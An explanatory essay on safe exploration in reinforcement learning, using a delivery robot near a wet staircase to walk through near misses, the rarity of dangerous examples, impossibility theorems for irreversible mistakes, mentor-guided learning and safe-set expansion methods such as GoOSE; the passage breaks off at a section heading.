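# Exploring near hazards so that learning agents can recognize danger

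## Hazards, near misses and why their boundary is hard to learn

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error while keeping every error survivable. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, improves its behavior by acting and observing the results. It matters most where mistakes do lasting damage, as with robots, vehicles and power grids. The agent has to avoid disaster, but it learns mainly from what happens to it, so if it has never come close to a disaster, it may not know where one begins. Researchers disagree about how close an agent should go.

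### Learning by trial and error

A delivery robot's route through an office building crosses a freshly mopped landing at the top of a staircase. The robot's state is its situation at one moment, including its distance from the top step, its speed and the floor's grip. An action is anything it can do next, such as braking or turning. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores its progress (say, one point per parcel delivered). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training runs in episodes, each a single attempt from start to finish. Much of it takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the world would respond to each action.

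Reward alone is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut along the edge of the landing lets the robot make two extra deliveries per episode but makes it fall down the stairs once in 10,000 episodes, and the designers subtract 1,000 points for a fall. The expected penalty is a tenth of a point per episode and the gain is two points, so a policy that maximizes return takes the shortcut. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to address this, including a constrained criterion, under which the agent maximizes the return while keeping another quantity, often a separate safety cost, within a fixed bound. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar quantity, a safety margin that gives each state a number, independent of reward, which drops below zero exactly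 when the agent has failed.

The agent also has to explore, acting to gain information as well as to earn reward from what it already knows. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time. García and Fernández describe most such methods as "blind to the risk of actions". If the robot acts at random one time in ten, and one random move in four would carry it over the edge, it has a 22% chance of falling in ten steps along the top of the stairs.

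Many exploration methods also have guarantees that hold only if the agent can get back from wherever it goes. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that this assumption rarely holds in practice. In their simulated terrain, an agent could drop down a cliff of any height but could not climb a steep one. A standard explorer, drawn to unseen ground, risked getting stuck. An explorer that made only moves it knew it could eventually reverse mapped the whole region it started in.

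### Where the danger begins

The wet landing is a hazard, something that can lead to harm if the robot acts wrongly. A fall that wrecks the robot or injures someone below would be a catastrophe, an outcome so severe or irreversible that it must not happen even once. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here are those where the robot has gone over the top step.

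Staying out of the failure set is not enough, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A robot sliding toward the stairs too fast to stop is still upright, undamaged and on level floor, but it is in a doomed state because no action can save it. The safe set consists of the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and the boundary separates the safe set from the doomed states.

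If the robot can only brake, that boundary lies at its stopping distance from the top step. This distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the robot's speed, μ the friction coefficient between wheels and floor, and g the acceleration of gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 19 centimetres to stop on a dry floor with μ at 0.6, and 1.15 metres on a wet floor with μ at 0.1. At double the speed, it needs 4.6 metres on the wet floor. Nothing visible happens when the robot crosses the boundary. At the lower speed on the wet floor, if it brakes 1.20 metres from the step, it stops five centimetres short. This is a near miss, a course of events that comes close to failure but ends without it. If it brakes at 1.10 metres, it falls because it has too little room to stop.

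Roboticists have long had names for states from which a robot can no longer avoid a collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall, and shows that the region of inevitable collision grows with the square of the speed while the obstacle stays the same size. His other example is a small airplane that has flown into a cave of winding corridors. A crash may be inevitable from anywhere in the cave, and therefore also from any state outside it where the plane can no longer avoid entering. He saw no practical way to identify such states accurately for systems that complex. *Inevitable collision states* extends the idea to moving obstacles. When outcomes are partly random, the boundary depends on probability, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state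 as viable if some policy can, with high probability, avoid failure from there over a set period.

If engineers cannot compute the boundary, the agent has to learn it from evidence that arrives late. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship hovering over the ground in one of five states. In state 3, exactly one action avoids a crash. In state 4, the spaceship has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. State 5 is the crash itself. The learner receives a failure signal only at state 5, so it has to work backward to discover that the crash was already unavoidable in state 4 and that only one action was safe in state 3. Similarly, a robot that falls down the stairs learns that something went wrong, but not when it could last have saved itself.

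A near miss supplies the other half of the information by showing that a point close to the boundary is safe. Together, the stop from 1.20 metres and the fall from 1.10 place the boundary within a ten-centimetre range at that speed and on that floor. For a similar reason, Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that training a self-driving car well requires data from narrow escapes as well as crashes.

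However, the agent may not need to learn the whole boundary. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) prove in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that an agent with a preferred way of acting needs to rule out only those fatal actions that it would otherwise choose over the best safe one. For example, a robot that never exceeds walking pace does not need to know what happens at a sprint. In their test on a simulated hovering craft, the learner began with a cautious guess and practiced for 20 episodes. Its final policy was within 2%, on average, of the best safe one, even though it failed to identify 43% of the safe actions. It also crashed four times during practice, which is a small number for a simulation but could be unacceptable for a real machine.

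An agent can also learn some of the boundary from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a self-driving car that has to check its brakes when rain starts, but only when it is safe to do so. The delivery robot could test its grip in the middle of the corridor and use the result to calculate its stopping distance at the stairs. This works only if the robot already knows that grip is what matters, and if the corridor is as wet as the landing.

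### Why examples of danger run out

To learn which states are dangerous, an agent needs examples labeled by whether they lead to failure, and the informative examples come from dangerous regions. A poor policy visits these regions often, but its failures do a lot of harm. A better policy visits them less and so collects fewer informative examples. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) describe the paradox that making a system safer reduces the frequency of the events it would learn from to improve further.

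Suppose the robot meets a certain hazard, such as a soapy landing, once in 10,000 episodes on average. The chance that it gets through n independent episodes without meeting the hazard is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That chance is still 37% after 10,000 episodes and drops to 5% only after about 30,000. The robot therefore needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of meeting the hazard at least once. At a minute per episode, that is three weeks of continuous driving for what may be a single example. If the robot then learns a route that takes it past soapy landings a tenth as often, it needs about 300,000 episodes. By the same calculation, 30,000 episodes without a fall support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that falls happen less than once in 10,000 episodes.

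Rare examples are also hard to learn from when they are mixed with many ordinary ones. A neural network learns by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from batches of data. Liu and Feng show that if only a fraction ρ of the data bears on safety, the rest contributes mostly noise, and the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be without that noise. If one sample in 10,000 is relevant, the learner needs at least 10,000 times as much data for the same precision. The theorem assumes that relevant and irrelevant samples produce gradients of similar size, which is most plausible early in training.

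Engineers often add a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely failure is from a given state and action. The critic is also trained on too few dangerous examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained only on experience from a policy designed to stay safe. It learned to rate that policy's careful moves but had seen almost none of the bolder, task-directed moves it would have to judge in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that as violations become rare, a critic's training data can fill up with safe samples until it forgets failures it had learned, and proposes storing unsafe examples separately. *Real-DRL* (2025) has the learner draw more heavily on past experience from the margin of safety whenever the real machine is near that margin. Both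 remedies only change how an agent uses the dangerous examples it already has, so it still needs another way to get its first ones.

### Recognizing, predicting and reacting

Even a good supply of examples may teach a robot less than it seems to, because coping with a hazard takes three abilities, and training can teach one without the others. The robot has to recognize the wet floor, predict that braking will take more than a metre, and slow down in time.

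Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found that Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, can recognize an obstacle without reacting adequately. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. A simple decoder detected the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the camera images (0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The plans depended far more on the car's previous speed than on its distance from the obstacle. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle broadside across the lane, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

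The model was able to brake. When the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, without changing the model's parameters, collisions in the plans fell to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions came from doomed states at the shortest range, eight metres, where a car or truck in the lane left no room to stop. Every hazard in the study was synthetic, and the model may not use information that a decoder can extract, so "recognition" here means only that the evidence was present. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that names the hazard and reasons that it should slow down, but then mostly brakes too little.

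Good results can mislead in the opposite direction. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed another driving model, VaVAM, the same video frame, its planned collisions fell to zero because its planned paths had become too short to reach the obstacle. Similarly, a robot that barely moves can avoid falling down stairs without recognizing the danger.

### A tiger or a book about tigers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in AI. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper also notes that a bad experiment in a video game loses some points, while one with a real helicopter can crash it. Designers can write a rule against each disaster when there are few of them and all are known in advance,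 but an agent that runs a power grid could cause too many for anyone to list.

They thought an agent could often do better than blind trial. Their example was someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the buyer already knows a little about tigers and that somebody once got close enough to one to write the book. An agent facing an unfamiliar hazard may have neither advantage. Even with the book, it must still match the description to the animal in front of it, and then act.

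Amodei and colleagues listed early versions of most of the approaches that researchers still pursue, which fall into four groups. The first is never to risk an irreversible mistake, and to ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy) whenever the outcome is in doubt. Proofs that exploration can destroy an agent support this position. The second is to go near the boundary under protection, for instance with a safety filter that overrides the agent's action when it predicts failure. A third, bolder approach is to fail on purpose where failure does little harm, above all in simulators, and to apply the lessons in the real world. The fourth is to learn from the failures and near misses of others.

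## The case for never risking an irreversible mistake

A robot that loses ten minutes to a wrong turn can make up the time tomorrow with a better route, but it cannot recover from wrecking itself on the stairs. Some researchers conclude that a learning agent should never risk an irreversible mistake, even for what it might learn. An agent cannot tell from its own experience which untried action is fatal, and if it explores thoroughly, it will eventually take that action. It should therefore avoid unfamiliar actions unless someone who knows better says they are safe. An agent that follows this rule learns more slowly and may never find the best policy. Several surprisingly strong theorems support this position.

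### Why standard guarantees need a way back

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a better-informed policy. The usual goal is for total regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. Many algorithms achieve this through optimism: they treat an untried action as if it might be excellent, try it, and drop it if its rewards are low.

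Optimism relies on the agent always being able to get back, an assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel questioned. Formally, an environment is ergodic if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a robot needs at most 50 steps to return from anywhere. Each mistake then loses the robot about 50 points at most. A thousand mistakes lose it 50,000 points, which is half a percent of what it could earn in ten million steps. But a single permanent mistake can lose it every point that was still to come. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) lists other assumptions that serve the same purpose, such as limiting the loss from any action or returning the agent to the start after each episode.

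Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, contrast assuming ergodicity with assuming bell-shaped noise, which often makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. An algorithm that assumes ergodicity can fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

### An agent that must try everything

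Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to a thorough learner without that assumption. Their agent never restarts, receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and cannot rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The value of its policy π, written V^π, is the expected return from now on, scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

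V*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0, with probability 1.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap between its performance and the best possible performance only on average over time. The strong and weak standards are both modest, because they define the best possible performance from the agent's current state. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

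The proof also needs the "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever.

It follows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a recognizable situation, such as standing on the landing, but tries some simple behavior there, such as rolling forward one step, only three times. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the fourth attempt and give the maximum reward forever afterward. Because the agent never makes that attempt, its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the agent stands on the landing, but the agent's own value always stays below 1 by some margin, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore make the fourth attempt and, by the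 same reasoning, every later one. Induction extends the argument to action sequences of any length.

Cohen and colleagues' last step concerns events that are accessible infinitely often, meaning that the agent keeps encountering a situation in which some sequence of actions would cause the event with probability at least ε. The agent performs that sequence infinitely often, and after N performances the chance that the event has still not happened is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1%, that bound is 37% after 100 performances and 0.004% after 1,000. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, because such opportunities may still recur,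 but ever more rarely.

Cohen and colleagues argue that incapacitation would be a huge loss for an advanced agent in the real world, because even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. They concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for lacking such means, and a delivery robot is probably closer to the chess program. A gate at the top of the stairs keeps the robot from falling down them and barely limits what else it can do. The theorem also sets no time limit, and it covers only agents that treat every computable environment as possible. Designers can avoid its conclusion by ruling some environments out, but that requires giving the agent some information about danger in advance.

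An agent that gives up asymptotic optimality can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them as it learns. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that this moment never comes. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, trying the uncertain action once at the outset is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it never tries again. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. His caution, like the Bayesian agent's, depended on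 what he already believed, so an agent with worse initial beliefs might still take the risk and jump.

### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a single choice. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the run lasts T steps, an agent that enters Hell has a regret of T − 1 relative to an informed policy that enters Heaven.

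Suppose the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p. Its expected regret is p(T − 1) if Heaven is on the right and (1 − p)(T − 1) if Heaven is on the left. For any p, at least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more, so no rule can guarantee lower expected regret than a coin toss. More computing power would not help, because the agent has no evidence about which side Heaven is on. Waiting would help only if it gave the agent such evidence.

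Plaut and colleagues sort the ways of dealing with irreversible errors into three groups: assume that all errors are recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or give it outside help. They count asymptotic optimality as a less obvious version of the first, because it measures performance only from the states the agent has reached. An agent permanently trapped in a bad state ("Hell") therefore still counts as optimal.

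Real hazards usually offer more clues than Heaven or Hell does. A mopped floor shines, and a robot that has skidded a little in the corridor has some evidence that wet floors are slippery. Heaven or Hell shows that success can't be guaranteed in every environment without assumptions, but it doesn't show that real dangers come without warning.

### When the agent can do nothing

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that does have clues, because similar situations have similar outcomes. In each round, the agent sees an input x, a list of numbers describing the situation, and either abstains or commits to running a policy that already works in familiar situations. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about the reward for committing, which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The distance ‖x‖ from a fully familiar input measures how unfamiliar x is. The reward for committing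 is positive at the fully familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Their first proof concerns an agent that always commits in the opening round. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin, and abstaining earns 0. The agent's expected regret is then at least L times the expected distance, minus 1, so if the expected distance is infinite, the expected regret is too. This can happen even when most inputs are close. For example, suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Three quarters of inputs lie within four units, but the average is infinite because each of the infinitely many possible distances adds 1 to it. Liaw and Plaut note that the proof also adapts to agents that abstain for a fixed number of rounds first, or that commit only with some constant probability.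 All these agents fail because they explore without checking how unfamiliar the input is.

An infinite expected distance is a strong assumption, and a delivery robot can do only finite damage. If the harm is limited, the expected harm from a careless first step is finite, though it may still exceed anything the agent could later gain.

Caution also has limits when every input is unfamiliar. The proof places every input at distance T from the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds, and a coin toss selects one of two worlds. In the good world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the bad world, the reward is 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for every input the agent will meet. The two worlds agree at the familiar input, so the agent can't use what it knows to tell them apart.

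If the agent ever commits, it has a 50% chance of being in the bad world and losing LT − 1 at once, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has a 50% chance of being in the good world and missing one point in every round, so its expected regret is T/2. An agent that commits only some of the time gets a weighted average of the two, which cannot be lower than the smaller one. With L at 1 and T at 1,000, the two values are 499.5 and 500. Both grow linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round will approach zero.

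This proof depends on inputs that lie farther away the longer the run lasts. When inputs come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm whose average regret does vanish. It commits only inside a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where the evidence does not already show that committing is harmful. The region can be larger in longer runs. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most informative when there are few.

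This algorithm learns from its mistakes and avoids only those too large to recover from, so even this attempt to do without a mentor permits small failures in situations close to familiar ones. It also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a robot in an empty corridor has but a car in fast traffic may not.

### Asking for help

An agent can also leave all its exploring to a mentor, as Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee does. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action it currently expects to earn the most reward.

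Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. By then it can predict what following the mentor would earn, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor can be mediocre at the task, but designers have to trust it not to cause the disaster they are worried about, and Mentee must consider the mentor's policy possible from the start.

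Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than its mentor. It also beat three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, which explored until they fell into traps. The test was small, and its mentor was ideally informed. Only Mentee's exploration is made safe, so it can still generalize badly and enter a trap when it acts on its own estimates.

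Delegative reinforcement learning, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2019, uses a stricter rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. According to Plaut and colleagues, the mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. With such a mentor, the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor falls short of it. The method assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses about the environment. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it could not apply the rule literally.

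*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces exact repetition with similarity and changes the goal. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, and the agent maximizes the product of these payoffs. A machine that is 99.9% safe each day has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of getting through 1,000 days. To have a 99% chance, it would need a daily risk of about 1 in 100,000. The paper therefore requires the total extra risk compared with the mentor's, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

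They first show that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

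With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and an L of 1, at least 9,000 sections go without a question. An agent that guesses in those sections takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

Doing better requires two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that a learner could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar inputs, so that using it at a distance d from where the mentor gave it adds at most L × d to the risk. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. Their algorithm mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, and learning limits how often that guess is wrong. To limit the harm from each error, the agent asks for help when the mentor has never recommended the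 action it is about to take on a close enough input.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible moves and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the rate at which it asks the mentor questions falls toward zero. But that rate can fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions used to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

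The method also requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the dry landing a hundred times with its mentor's approval, and its sensors cannot detect water. When the landing has just been mopped, it still looks familiar, so the robot does not ask its mentor for help, even though it now needs six times the distance to stop. A state description that included grip would distinguish the wet floor from the dry one, but its designer would have to know beforehand that grip matters.

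### What zero violations would cost

Some algorithms without a mentor appear to combine safety with low regret, but the measure of regret can hide failures. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that many guarantees let an overcautious episode cancel out an unsafe one, so an agent could score zero regret on that measure while being unsafe in every second episode. They count violations without giving credit for extra caution elsewhere. Under their algorithm, the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but it is not zero.

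Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prove that an agent with no known safe actions cannot perform well in every environment without some violations. In their model, each of S states has a hidden safety cost between 0 and 1, and a violation is the amount by which that cost exceeds a set limit. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most 1/24 of the maximum possible reward in every environment, then in at least one environment its expected violations over T steps total on the order of √(ST). For 100 states and a million steps, that is on the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per step.

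Xiong and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this rate. It treats every state as safe until the evidence shows otherwise. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the algorithm's total violations stay below a ceiling that hardly depends on how long it runs. The model assumes that the agent starts afresh each episode, so it survives these violations. Where a single violation would be fatal, the bound supports the case for caution, because an uninformed agent cannot perform well without committing violations.

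The alternative is to forbid violations altogether. The agent must then begin with actions it knows are safe, and it may never get beyond them. For example, a robot allowed only to stand still never learns how far it slides. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give an example in which an action is a list of numbers and its safety depends on a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The only action known to be safe is all zeros. Its weighted sum is zero whatever the weights are, so repeating it teaches the agent nothing.

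More generally, suppose the agent can't prove any other action safe by learning from its known safe actions. If the best known safe action is worse than the best safe action overall by c, regret is at least c × T. But for a weighted-sum constraint, Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret that grows roughly as √T when the agent starts with a small ball of known safe actions around zero. The agent can then try scaled-down versions of an action and expand the set it knows to be safe.

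### Where the outside knowledge comes from

These results make a strong case that an agent cannot learn safely from nothing, but a weaker case for avoiding hazards altogether. Every way around the impossibility proofs relies on outside knowledge, whether as initial probabilities, a familiar region, a set of safe actions or a mentor, and the proofs do not require that knowledge to come from a person. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues note that existing data could replace many of the agent's questions. Some of the knowledge could also come from a simulator, if its stairs and floors resemble the real ones, or from training on the kind of simulated catastrophes Paul Christiano has proposed.

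Plaut and colleagues doubt that training in controlled settings is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it is in use. This objection is fair, but it also applies to relying on mentors. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if the agent proposed it. Mentors are also scarce, and Liaw and Plaut think it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor.

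Asking a mentor can also teach an agent what to do without teaching it where danger begins. In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees which action the mentor chooses but never how risky the alternatives were. A robot that copies its mentor's early braking will stop safely on the landing without knowing whether it had five centimetres or five metres to spare. It has not learned to predict danger, so if the floor becomes more slippery, it cannot work out how much earlier to brake.

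Some proponents of caution see a use for lesser harms. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as a person learns to handle food more carefully after serious food poisoning, though their model does not yet allow for this. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to parenting. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child can recover from accidents: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the parents step back, the child should be able to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

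## The case for approaching the boundary under protection

A robot would have to brake later than its mentor and stop closer to the stairs to find out how much room it has to spare. Many researchers think a learning agent should do this, provided something keeps it from going over the edge. That protection can be a calculation that limits how far the agent moves at a time, or a human or automatic guard that takes over when the agent is about to fail.

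### What there is to gain near the edge

If the only possible results of a probe are "safe" and "failed", it can be informative only if it might fail. Suppose an agent knows only that a hazard begins somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8 on a line from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely. A probe at 0.3 is certain to be safe, so the agent learns nothing from it. A probe at 0.7 halves the range whether it is safe or fails, which gives one bit of information. A probe at 0.61 has a 5% chance of failing and gives 0.29 bits on average.

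Approaching the boundary can also increase reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that maximize reward while keeping their average safety cost within a limit. It proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward would break the limit, then the best policy that respects the limit has an average cost exactly equal to it. The proof mixes policies. Suppose a cautious policy earns 10 points per episode at a cost of 2, a reckless one earns 20 at a cost of 12, and the limit is 5. A robot that follows the reckless policy in 30% of episodes and the cautious one in the rest earns 13 points on average at a cost of exactly 5. Any policy with a cost below the limit can be improved by mixing it with a higher-reward policy in this way, so no such policy can be the best.

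One training method splits each update into two parts. The first raises the reward while leaving the cost roughly unchanged, and the second moves the cost toward the limit, raising it if the policy is too cautious and lowering it if the policy is over the limit. On one simulated navigation task, this method earned more reward than two rival methods, which settled at costs well below the limit.

The "boundary" in this theorem is a budget for average cost, and training can approach it from the unsafe side. For a true catastrophe the budget is zero. Since costs cannot be negative, every acceptable policy is already exactly at the limit, so the theorem is no reason for a robot to go nearer the stairs. The stopping-distance example is a more direct argument for approaching the boundary. A robot that gets more reward by driving faster should drive at the highest speed from which it can still stop,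 and it cannot work out that speed without knowing where the boundary is.

### Ten probes on a line

Suppose now that the edge is at 0.7 and everything beyond it is a failure. An agent that knows only that the edge is somewhere between 0 and 1 could find it by bisection, always probing the middle of the remaining interval. Its first five probes are 0.5 (safe), 0.75 (failed), 0.625 (safe), 0.6875 (safe) and 0.71875 (failed). Ten probes narrow the interval to 1/1024, but five of them land in the hazard. Bisection works well for a computer searching a list, where a failed probe does no harm, but a robot using it to find the top of a staircase would fall five times.

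The agent can do much better if it gets a graded signal. Suppose that at each position x it can measure its safety margin, 0.7 − x, and that it knows a slope limit L = 2, meaning the margin never drops by more than 2 per unit of distance. (The true slope is 1, but the agent doesn't know that.) If the margin at x is m, then after a step of length s it is at least m − L × s, so any step up to m/L is safe. From 0, where the margin is 0.7, the agent can move to 0.35. There the margin is 0.35, so it can move another 0.175. Every step covers half the remaining distance, so after ten steps the agent is 0.7/1024 from the edge, as close as bisection came, and it has not failed once.

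The slope limit the agent assumes determines whether it stays safe and how quickly it approaches the edge. If it assumes a limit of 10, it stays safe but is still 0.24 from the edge after ten steps. If it assumes 0.8, its first step is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which takes it into the hazard.

A slope limit can look generous and still be too low. The delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, and its margin is the distance to the top step minus its stopping distance. On an even floor, the margin shrinks by one metre for every metre travelled, so a slope limit of 2 seems ample. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the step on dry floor, its margin is 1.31 metres, and the limit implies that it can advance 65 centimetres before checking again. But if the floor is wet from 1.1 metres before the step, that move leaves the robot 85 centimetres from the step when it needs 1.15 metres to stop. The limit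 fails because the margin drops abruptly by almost a metre at the edge of the puddle.

The method also stops working if the signal is only "safe" or "failed". All safe positions then look the same, so the agent cannot judge how long its next step can be. It could limit itself to one failure by moving in steps of 1/1024, but it would need 717 probes and could not find the edge without that failure.

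### Expanding a safe set

Real measurements are noisy, and safety usually depends on more than one number, so researchers often replace the exact margin with an estimate from a Gaussian process. This statistical model assumes that similar situations have similar values. It uses a few measurements to estimate a quantity everywhere else, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which uses a Gaussian process to expand a set of safe decisions step by step.

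Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a more economical successor, GoOSE. Its safety rule resembles the one on the line, but uses a pessimistic estimate of the margin. If l(z) is the lower end of the confidence interval at a safe point z, then a new point x counts as safe when

l(z) − L × distance(x, z) ≥ 0.

Suppose the agent at 0.35 estimates its margin as 0.35, give or take 0.05. With a slope limit of 2, it can move 0.15 instead of 0.175. Repeated measurements shrink the uncertainty and let it move further. When moves can be irreversible, the agent also rules out any point it cannot both reach and leave along a safe path.

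Like Sridharan and Yoo's agent, GoOSE must start with a seed, a small set of decisions it knows are safe. The margin must also vary smoothly. As Turchetta and colleagues point out, if the margin could jump anywhere, the agent could learn whether a decision was safe only by trying it. If both conditions hold and the noise is suitable, they prove that with high probability GoOSE never makes an unsafe decision and needs only a bounded number of measurements to learn, to a chosen accuracy, which decisions it can safely reach from the seed.

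SafeOpt is designed to learn the whole boundary, including parts that are irrelevant to the task. GoOSE takes suggestions from an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety, and explores the boundary only where needed to approve or reject a suggestion. This is similar to the result of Massiani and colleagues that an agent need not identify every fatal action.

The researchers tested GoOSE on a simulated rover crossing terrain taken from real elevation maps of 16 places on Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% of the measurements that an earlier method with similar guarantees needed. But they did not run the exact algorithm that the proof covers. Because it is hard to estimate how fast an unknown function can change, they used the model's confidence intervals directly, and they made those intervals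 narrower than the theory requires. They also tuned the model for each site beforehand with 1,000 noisy measurements from across the map. On a real mission these might come from satellite images, but an agent facing an entirely unfamiliar hazard would not have them.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

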